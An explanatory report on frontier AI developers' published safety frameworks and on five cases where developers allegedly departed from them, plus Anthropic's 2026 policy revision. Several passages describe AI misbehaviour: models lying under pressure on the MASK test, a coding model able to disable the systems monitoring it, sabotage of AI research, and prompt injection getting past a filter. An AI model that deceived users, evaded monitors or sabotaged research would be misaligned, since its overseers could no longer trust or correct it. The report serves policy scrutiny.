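# How regulators, peers and the press respond when AI developers depart from their published safety commitments

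## What AI developers have promised and who can hold them to it

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, have published promises about how they will test those models, protect them from theft and, if necessary, withhold them. A published safety commitment is a developer's public statement that it will or will not do something specific for safety. Some commitments are single sentences in a list agreed with a government, while others fill a company document of twenty pages or more.

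Nearly all of AI developers' published safety commitments began as voluntary promises that no agency had the job of checking. Critics have since accused several developers of departing from them, and regulators, rival companies, employees, watchdog groups and journalists have had to decide how to react.

### What a safety framework contains

The most detailed commitments are in safety frameworks, published documents in which developers set out which model capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025 and identifies nine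 recurring elements.

The commitments consist mainly of four kinds of provision. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Thresholds usually cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Security for model weights protects the numbers a model learns in training, since anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls. Deployment safeguards, such as automated misuse detection, keep users from getting dangerous help from a released model. Halting conditions specify when the developer will stop a release, or stop training altogether, because its safeguards are not ready.

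| Element | What the developer undertakes | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To name the abilities that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | To guard the weights against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | To prevent misuse of released models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | To hold back a model whose safeguards are not ready | 9 |
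| Conditions for halting development | To stop building such a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | To test in ways that do not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Evaluation timing | To test at stated points or intervals | 9 |
| Accountability | To set up internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Updating | To revise the framework over time | 12 |

All twelve companies allow themselves to change their frameworks, and four set no condition for stopping development. Most of the frameworks also cover only catastrophic harm. The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) described such harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets nearly the same threshold.

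The typical commitment has an if-then form, as Anthropic's chief executive explained at the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England (Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). If a model shows a certain dangerous capability, the company will not release it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards are in place.

Under its 2023 policy, for example, Anthropic would treat a model as dangerous in the area of biological weapons if access to it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow. Before training such a model further, the company would need security strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights and that even a state could do so only at significant expense. Before the company released the model, leading experts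 would have to attack its safeguards at length and fail to extract seriously useful help.

The commitment works only if the company notices the capability in time. Anthropic therefore promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the computing power behind a model that also counts improvements in training methods. It designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the level that triggers a warning and the level at which a model becomes dangerous. Suppose those levels are 1 unit and 6 units. A model tested just below 1 passes, and the next test, just below 4, triggers the warning before the model reaches 6.

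Anthropic's response to the alarm depends on how well it has prepared. If the required security already exists, the company activates it and training continues. Otherwise, training pauses while the company works out how close the model is to the threshold. If it decides the test was too cautious, it writes new tests, amends the policy and resumes training. Training stays stopped if the company concludes that the danger is near, until the safeguards exist. If a model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

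Anthropic's staff design the test with some outside experts, and the company both decides whether an alarm was false and pays for the pause. To check whether Anthropic kept its word, an outsider would need the test results and the reasoning behind the decision, but Anthropic promised to publish results only "where possible". All frameworks that rely on the developer's own judgement have this problem.

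### The promises from 2023 to 2026

The first broad set of commitments came out of Washington. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had each accepted eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September and Apple in July 2024, which makes sixteen companies in the count of Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

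Companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) promised to "red-team" their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find flaws, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They promised to protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws and develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. They also promised to publish a report with every significant new model, covering its safety tests, limitations and effects on society. Developers call this report a system card or model card. The last two commitments, to research societal risks and to use AI against problems such as cancer and climate change, are so general that it is hard to imagine a company clearly breaking them.

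Even the specific promises had limited reach. In the July text, reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. By September, they applied only to models more powerful than the company's own best. Under either wording, a developer could release a weaker model without a report and still keep its word. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the commitments outlived President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded.

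The companies also did not explain how the results of red-teaming would affect the decision to release a model, as the research institute GovAI noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. A developer could therefore find something alarming in testing and still release the model without contradicting the commitments.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023 provided such a link. Anthropic built it on an idea from ARC Evals, now called METR, and modeled its structure on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. AI Safety Level 1 covers harmless systems such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. Level 3 is the one in the biological weapons example, and Anthropic promised to define level 4 before first training a level 3 model.

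Anthropic's central promise was to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to make them safe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to have a designated officer report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust, but the published text had to show the change before it took effect. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly ahead. It has revised the policy several times, most drastically in 2026.

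OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and a model's ability to act on its own. A model counted as high in the second area if, for example, it gave meaningful help to someone with an introductory biology course in creating a known threat. OpenAI would grade each model with and without safeguards. It would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards, and would develop further only those that scored high or below. OpenAI presented the framework as one more way of meeting its White House commitments. The 2025 edition used two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", instead of the four grades, and no longer tracked persuasion.

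Google DeepMind announced its framework on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) in the policy archive AGORA. The company's current page (Google DeepMind, 2025) includes version 3.1, from April 2026, which adds a class of "tracked" capability levels in some areas.

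Such frameworks became an international undertaking four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Nine of the sixteen signatories had already accepted the White House commitments: the seven companies of July 2023, plus Cohere and IBM. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the other seven as xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Four more companies joined later.

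Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes well beyond the White House list. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, to explain how they chose them and to monitor how close their models came to them. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. They could change their approach as the science developed, but had to give their reasons in public. They could withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit.

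The earlier, March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks, ten of them from original Seoul signatories. METR mentions IBM and Samsung as examples of companies with similar documents. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai appear in neither group, though METR did not aim to compile a complete list. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that seventeen companies in China, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess the safety of models before release.

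Some of these promises now have legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York has passed a similar law. In the European Union, developers can use a voluntary code that includes such frameworks to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act.

### Why a voluntary promise can matter

Voluntary safety promises have consequences when other people act on them, even if breaking them carries no penalty, but there is a good case for expecting little from them. Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary measures carry no penalties and often no monitoring, so a company can sign, do little and still appear responsible. When they scored the companies that signed the White House commitments, using public documents, the average was 53%.

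Governments rely on companies' promises when they decide whether to legislate. The Biden administration called the commitments a "bridge to government action", and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments had to lead to binding rules. A newsletter comment, *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, raised the possibility that companies could instead ease the pressure for regulation by keeping such promises in good faith. Amodei described Anthropic's policy as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. A legislature that waits because companies have promised to restrain themselves loses time if they break that promise.

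Promises also influence people who decide where to work or invest. Amodei spent 10 to 20% of his working time for three months on Anthropic's policy, and one of his co-founders spent half of theirs. Amodei told the summit that this sent employees a meaningful signal that the leadership was serious about safety. An engineer may join a company because of such a signal. Investors who read the policy learned that the company might stop training its most valuable product, and business partners learned that they would keep access to existing models if training stopped.

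Rival companies have the most direct stake in whether a developer keeps its commitments. A company that delays a model for safety loses less if its competitors would do the same, so each has reason to watch whether the others' promises are real. Amodei hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies copied and improved one another's frameworks. Anthropic also tried to guard against the reverse by committing to measure the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI, so that it would not use a rival's dangerous model as an excuse to release its own.

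### The audiences and their sanctions

An audience here is any group that can see whether a developer keeps its promises and can sanction it for departing from them. Formal sanctions are penalties or orders imposed through law, such as fines or injunctions. Informal sanctions are adverse consequences without legal force, such as public criticism, low ratings, resignations or lost business.

Only regulators, legislators, state attorneys general and courts can impose formal sanctions. To do so, they need a law that applies, and for most of the period since 2023 no law dealt specifically with safety frameworks. They can also criticise a company in public or threaten new legislation.

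Peers, meaning rival developers, can criticise a departure, refuse to cooperate or advertise their own stricter practice. They can also follow the example and loosen their own commitments, which rewards the company that moved first. Staff often know of a departure before outsiders do. They can object internally, report to the board, speak to a regulator or journalist, or resign, and resignations hurt a company that is short of skilled researchers. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to creating a channel for reporting non-compliance, with an option for anonymity, by the time it reached level 3.

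Watchdog groups, which here include independent evaluators and campaigning organisations, compare what companies promised with what they published. They issue ratings and open letters and file complaints with the authorities. Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, told the UK government that he expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. But few people will read a framework, so most depend on these groups and the press for that judgement.

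Journalists can put pressure on developers through publicity, and they can ask governments and others why they have not acted. When the Seoul commitments appeared, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report about an earlier promise. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release, but three had reportedly not yet given it access. The magazine asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, and the ministry answered that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

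## What counts as a departure, tested on five cases

A departure is any gap between a developer's published commitment and its later conduct. Politico reported that three developers had not yet opened their models to British testers. They might have broken a promise, been late in keeping one, or never promised access by a particular date. Critics tend to call any of these a violation.

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for dangerous abilities before release. If it releases an untested model while the promise stands, that is a breach, because the conduct contradicts a commitment still in force on any reasonable reading of the text. If it argues that the promise did not apply because the product was only an update, the case is a contested reading. If it sets a date and does what it promised late or not at all, that is a missed deadline. If it changes the promise itself, before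 or instead of breaking it, that is a revision.

The developer might also announce that it ran the tests but publish nothing about them. Outsiders then cannot verify that it kept its promise. An unverifiable promise is not in itself a departure, since the company may have done everything it said, but any breach stays hidden unless someone inside the company reveals it.

To classify a case, an observer needs the text of the commitment in force at the time, a record of what the developer did and the developer's explanation. The explanation matters because many commitments contain exceptions. The categories do not measure danger, because a company can breach a rule that has little to do with safety, and can also remove an important safety rule by revising its policy.

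### xAI's late framework and its honesty limit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, signed the Seoul commitments and so owed the public a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. On 10 February it published an eight-page draft that applied only to "future models not currently in development". Most of the limits in it were placeholders, such as "X%" with a suggested figure beside it. In the draft, xAI (2025) wrote that it planned to release an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May.

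xAI did not publish a new version by the deadline, as Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported four days later. It published the finished framework on 20 August, 102 days late, and did not mention the delay in it. In the meantime, xAI had released Grok 4, and researchers at rival companies had criticised its safety record. Gallagher counts from the Seoul deadline and puts the delay at six months in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies.

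xAI clearly missed its own deadline, although it had written of a plan and not of a promise. Whether it also missed the Seoul deadline depends on whether a draft with blanks in place of limits counts as a framework. The Seoul signatories had promised to set thresholds and explain them, and xAI had put off choosing most of its own.

The August version set a firm criterion for deploying a system, "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025). MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model will contradict itself under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, then asks about the same matter in a separate setting to establish what the model otherwise treats as true, and compares the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent view and explicitly contradicts it under pressure.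 Evasive answers and answers to questions on which the model has no consistent view do not count as lies.

xAI reported these rates for models it released after setting the limit:

| Model and mode | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate | Under 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | No |
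| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |

xAI published the card for the first of these models six days after the rule. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company acknowledged that the rate was higher than Grok 4's. It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, since that training teaches the model to answer any request that does not show clear intent to do something prohibited. xAI concluded that the result raised no serious concerns, because it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Yet xAI also wrote in the card that customers could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running most of its usual safety tests.

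Gallagher says xAI claimed that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but the card does not mention the limit. Gallagher also objects that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it carries out tasks on a computer as an agent than when it only answers questions.

xAI did leave itself an exception. At the end of the August framework it wrote that for some types of release the benefits might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that would help trusted defenders more than attackers. The February draft had a stricter sentence just before this passage, under which safeguards were adequate "only if" the benchmark results were within the stated thresholds. xAI removed that sentence in August.

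The release of Grok Code Fast 1 was a breach, and the evidence is xAI's own figure. The exception for special types of release does not excuse this coding model, because xAI argued only that the risk was small, never that the benefits outweighed it. Also, if the exception covered any product the company found useful, the limit could never stop a release.

The next model, Grok 4 Fast, was a clearer breach because it is a general-purpose model, so xAI could not explain the result by pointing to coding. Users can run it without its reasoning step to get quicker answers, and in that mode it exceeded the limit by 13 percentage points. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI called the increase in dishonesty noticeable and advised developers who needed truthful answers to keep reasoning on and add an instruction to be honest. With such an instruction, the dishonesty rate fell to 21% with reasoning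 and 54% without reasoning, so the quicker mode still exceeded the limit. xAI nonetheless judged that the model was low risk.

The same card casts doubt on another statement in the August framework. xAI wrote in the framework that it uses the system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before every conversation, to tell its models directly not to deceive users. In the card, xAI first reported giving Grok 4 Fast such an instruction but then reported that the deployed prompt did not include one, so at least one of these statements was wrong.

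Grok 4.1 Thinking, by contrast, complied. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 49%, one percentage point under the limit. Gallagher gives this figure as an honesty rate, which would mean a dishonesty rate of 51% and a third breach. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of such a score is about 1.6 points, so a similar set of questions could easily have put the model over the limit, but xAI's rule applies to the measured rate.

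An outsider who applies the rule has to rely on xAI's measurements, which have not always been right. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed an error in how it had run a different test for its earlier cards, one that measured how often models refuse harmful requests. The company had described that test as multilingual but had run only the English questions.

xAI's second numerical limit leaves more room for dispute. Its models may answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The filter that protects Grok 4.1 missed 3% of restricted biology questions, which is within the limit. It missed 20% when the questions came with a prompt injection, meaning text designed to override the system's instructions. xAI did not specify whether the limit applies to questions disguised in this way.

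xAI (2025) kept the honesty limit, with identical wording, in the framework it published in December to comply with California's SB 53. *Grok 4.20 System Card* (xAI, 2026) reports a much lower rate for the single-agent version. It gives no rate for the multi-agent version, because the test requires instructions that interfere with those of the individual agents, so nobody outside xAI can tell whether that version met the limit.

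xAI has since taken a different approach. In the framework in effect from 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) relies on risk tiers, safety margins and an overall judgement of the evidence. The passages on loss of control and on accepting risk contain no numerical limit for MASK. This is a revision, and it makes a future departure harder to prove.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If so, xAI's breaches of the limit added little danger of that kind. The company still released models that failed a condition it had set for itself at most a few weeks earlier.

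### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's case depends on what a table means. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) presents a model that writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had not proved that the model reached this threshold, but could not rule it out after testing.

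The framework's main table lists the risk and the required safeguards for each threshold. For High cybersecurity, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to stop a model from escaping human oversight and doing severe harm. They apply to internal use because a model with strong hacking skills, working on OpenAI's own computers, might be able to disable the systems that monitor it. For external deployment, the table separately requires safeguards against misuse by customers.

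OpenAI did not put these misalignment safeguards in place. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex* card, the company described a system that had monitored its employees' use of such models for five months. Because the system reviews activity only after the fact, OpenAI conceded that it does not prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a "Safeguards Report", the document in which the company shows that its protections suffice. Gallagher contrasts this concession with the card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that it was activating the associated safeguards.

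OpenAI defended itself in a note in the card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI promised to make this clearer in future versions. A spokesperson said that the model had not shown such autonomy (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026).

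The quoted phrase comes from the framework's risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model able to bypass its technical controls would be dangerous in conjunction with long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading is that a safeguard exists to address a risk, so it is unnecessary where the risk cannot arise. The safeguards column is also headed "guidelines", which suggests some flexibility.

The framework's text supports the critics more than OpenAI. The safeguards column states other conditions, such as whether deployment is internal or external, but does not mention autonomy. A second table, on abilities that OpenAI was still studying, also supports the critics. Its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any of the main risk areas, without first requiring OpenAI to show that the model is autonomous. In OpenAI's favour, that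 entry's column is headed "potential response", and the company wrote that it would set deployment milestones as its understanding matured.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two other critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its defence works only if the model lacks long-range autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitute tests and on the judgement of its own experts. Those experts had mixed evidence to weigh:

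- In exercises that simulate attacks on a computer network, the model solved 12 of 15 scenarios, against about half for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks.
- The security company Irregular gave the model a set of attack scenarios that required planning over many stages, and it solved none of them.
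- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that covert deception was rare. It also found that the model was better than earlier ones at sabotaging AI research when a tester told it to do so.

The Midas Project, which made the original allegation, argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. The timing affects the classification. If OpenAI had changed the table in January, the change would have counted as a revision, and critics could have judged the new rule on its merits. Instead, OpenAI explained its intention in the same document in which it reported the gap.

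OpenAI's reading of the framework is contested, and it is the weaker one. But it has some basis in the framework's reasoning, so the release does not meet the strict definition of a breach.

Even if everyone had agreed that the safeguards were necessary, it would have been hard to settle what they had to achieve. The framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that another LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticised as too vague to mean much. That vagueness is less of a problem here because OpenAI conceded that it did not consider its monitoring sufficient. The outcome matters more than it would have a year earlier, since SB 53 now obliges large developers to follow their frameworks.

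### Google's late model card and its unannounced update

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model that anyone could use for free. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, describes it in the timeline *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* as arguably the most capable model any company had released by then. Google published no information about its safety tests until 16 April, 22 days later, when it relabelled essentially the same model a "preview" and issued a model card.

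Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a card because it considered the release experimental. A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model internally before release. Google did not answer when Fortune asked directly whether the British government's AI Security Institute had taken part. The first card did not mention outside testers, but a new version on 28 April referred to "third party external testers" without naming them. British legislators later wrote to the company about the case.

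Three promises apply to this case, and they lead to different verdicts. In the White House commitments, Google promised to publish a report with every significant new model. Those commitments contain no exception for experiments, and calling a model experimental means little when the whole public can use it. They also don't specify a number of days for publishing the report. Google's position rests on a contested and weak reading of the commitments.

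The second promise is from Seoul, where Google agreed to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it. PauseAI accuses the company of violating the spirit of this commitment by publishing late and omitting outside tests from its first report. But Google said it had assessed the model before release, as the text requires. Without evidence to the contrary, the late model card shows only that the public could not check Google's claim for three weeks.

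PauseAI's stronger charge concerns another Seoul commitment, in which companies agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risk. In the further technical reports it published up to June 2025, Google did not identify the testers or state whether any government was involved. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. Google could reply that the commitment requires a general account of how it works with outsiders, not a list of testers for each model. That reading is possible, so the case falls short of a breach. But a reporter asked Google directly, and it could have answered in a sentence.

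The dispute over Deep Think is about what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models that reasons for longer before it answers. According to Gallagher, the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

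When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied. After a further question, Google said that it had done additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from the timing that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that users had therefore been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

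Google's first answer relied on which underlying model was used. Under the clause Gallagher quotes, however, the test is how much an update improves performance, whatever the model is called. A rise to 2.7 times the earlier score looks material. Part of the rise may come from longer reasoning, since the comparison is with Gemini 3 Pro in its ordinary mode, but longer reasoning can also make a model better at dangerous tasks. Google's reading is contested, and the critics' reading fits the clause better.

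The second answer changes the verdict. If Google evaluated the update before launch, it kept the promise, because the quoted clause requires evaluations and does not mention publishing them. Nobody outside the company could confirm during the week in question whether it had evaluated the update.

A company could avoid its own rules by calling a new model an update. Developers now change their products continually and decide which changes get a new name, so a commitment that applies to each new model depends on the company's naming. A commitment that applies to a rise in performance needs a figure for how large a rise counts. Anthropic's 2023 policy had such a figure, a fourfold increase in effective compute, but Google's term "material" leaves the decision to Google.

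### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", where ASL stands for AI Safety Level. The reason for this order was that a company training a level 3 model without knowing what level 4 looks like might reach level 4 without noticing.

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic protected at level 3. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested a novice might be able to synthesise something like COVID with the model's help. Anthropic had updated its policy on 14 May, and the new text did not fully define level 4. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, argued on the day of the release that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

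A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". In October 2024 Anthropic had changed the meaning of the levels. They now refer to increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and the company no longer has to define the next level in advance. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy does set capability thresholds for level 4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had gone further. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to write both the thresholds and early-warning tests for them before it trained a level 3 model, and the 2025 policy did not describe those tests in detail.

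Under the definitions, this is a revision rather than a breach, because Anthropic had replaced the promise seven months before it released Claude Opus 4, although Obsolete is right that the new text requires less than the old one. There is also some doubt about whether the company had "reached" level 3. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and it reserved the right to relax them later.

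Obsolete's remaining complaint was that few people could have noticed the change. Its article at first implied that Anthropic had not disclosed the change, but later carried a correction. The summary of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic met its duty to publish changes, but a reader who relied on the summary would still have believed that the 2023 promise stood.

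The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could rewrite the policy whenever it liked, pointing to the roles of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in any change. Obsolete questioned whether the trust was fully in place. TIME had reported that the trust would choose three of the company's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors. The deadline may have been missed, but the list does not show how many of the four the trust had chosen. Anthropic had not answered a question about this when the article appeared.

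Anthropic kept the central part of its commitment. When it found that a model might be dangerous, it released the model with stronger protection for the weights and with classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content about weapons.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In the oldest of the five cases, OpenAI made a promise that outsiders never had the means to check. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team to study how people could keep control of AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It pledged to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

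Commentators often shortened this to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, which would have been a much larger promise. If the company had secured 100 units by July 2023, the pledge covered 20 units in total. If its supply later grew to 1,000 units, those 20 would be only 2% of it. The pledge also had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have provided almost nothing for three years and still met it in the fourth.

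In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never provided the promised share. OpenAI said it was integrating the work into its wider research. That made the pledge even harder to trace, because the company could now count safety research by any of its teams toward the 20%.

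Fortune's sources alleged a breach, and Leike's account gives the allegation some support, but neither establishes it, since more than three years of the four-year period remained when OpenAI dissolved the team. Outsiders could not check the pledge because OpenAI did not publish its total computing power as of July 2023, a record of what safety researchers received, or a rule for which research counted.

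## Changing the promise instead of breaking it: Anthropic's 2026 policy revision

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it no longer promises to pause when its safeguards fall behind its models. It removed the promise before any model was publicly known to require a pause, so it revised the commitment rather than breaching it. The revision still weakened a commitment that people had relied on.

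A company can replace a rule with a better one after finding that it does harm or measures the wrong thing. A company can also drop a good rule because keeping it is about to become expensive, and it will probably say that it has learned from experience in that case too. To tell which has happened, an observer has to look at what the company changed, when, and why.

### What changed in version 3.0

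Up to version 2.2, of May 2025, Anthropic's policy kept the if-then form of 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other contains what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic does not commit to following that list alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for GovAI, compare the old and new clauses. The main differences are these:

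| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop training or delay release until the required safeguards exist | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safety levels | Rising levels of safeguards, set out for abilities beyond those of current models | Levels describe existing safeguards only; for future abilities, developers should make a "strong argument" that risk is low |
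| Theft by states | Level 4 security for more dangerous models | A recommendation to the industry; Anthropic keeps its level 3 protections |
| AI research | One threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, another for dramatically faster progress | A single threshold: fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
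| Planning | Broad standards for higher levels, with little detail on how to reach them | A public Roadmap of goals that are not binding |

Anthropic will still delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that reaches the new AI research threshold, if the company has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay such a model if all its relevant competitors can make that argument and Anthropic cannot. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If their case depends heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

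Anthropic describes security using a scale from the research institute RAND. A company at SL4 could protect its model weights from state-level attackers, and one at SL5 could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The old policy's level 4 corresponded roughly to SL4. That standard now appears only in the recommendations for the industry.

The change to the AI research threshold removed a duty that might have applied soon. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. The new threshold is far higher, and Anthropic only recommends such an explanation even for models that reach it. Williams and Freund expect some of this analysis may appear in the Risk Reports instead.

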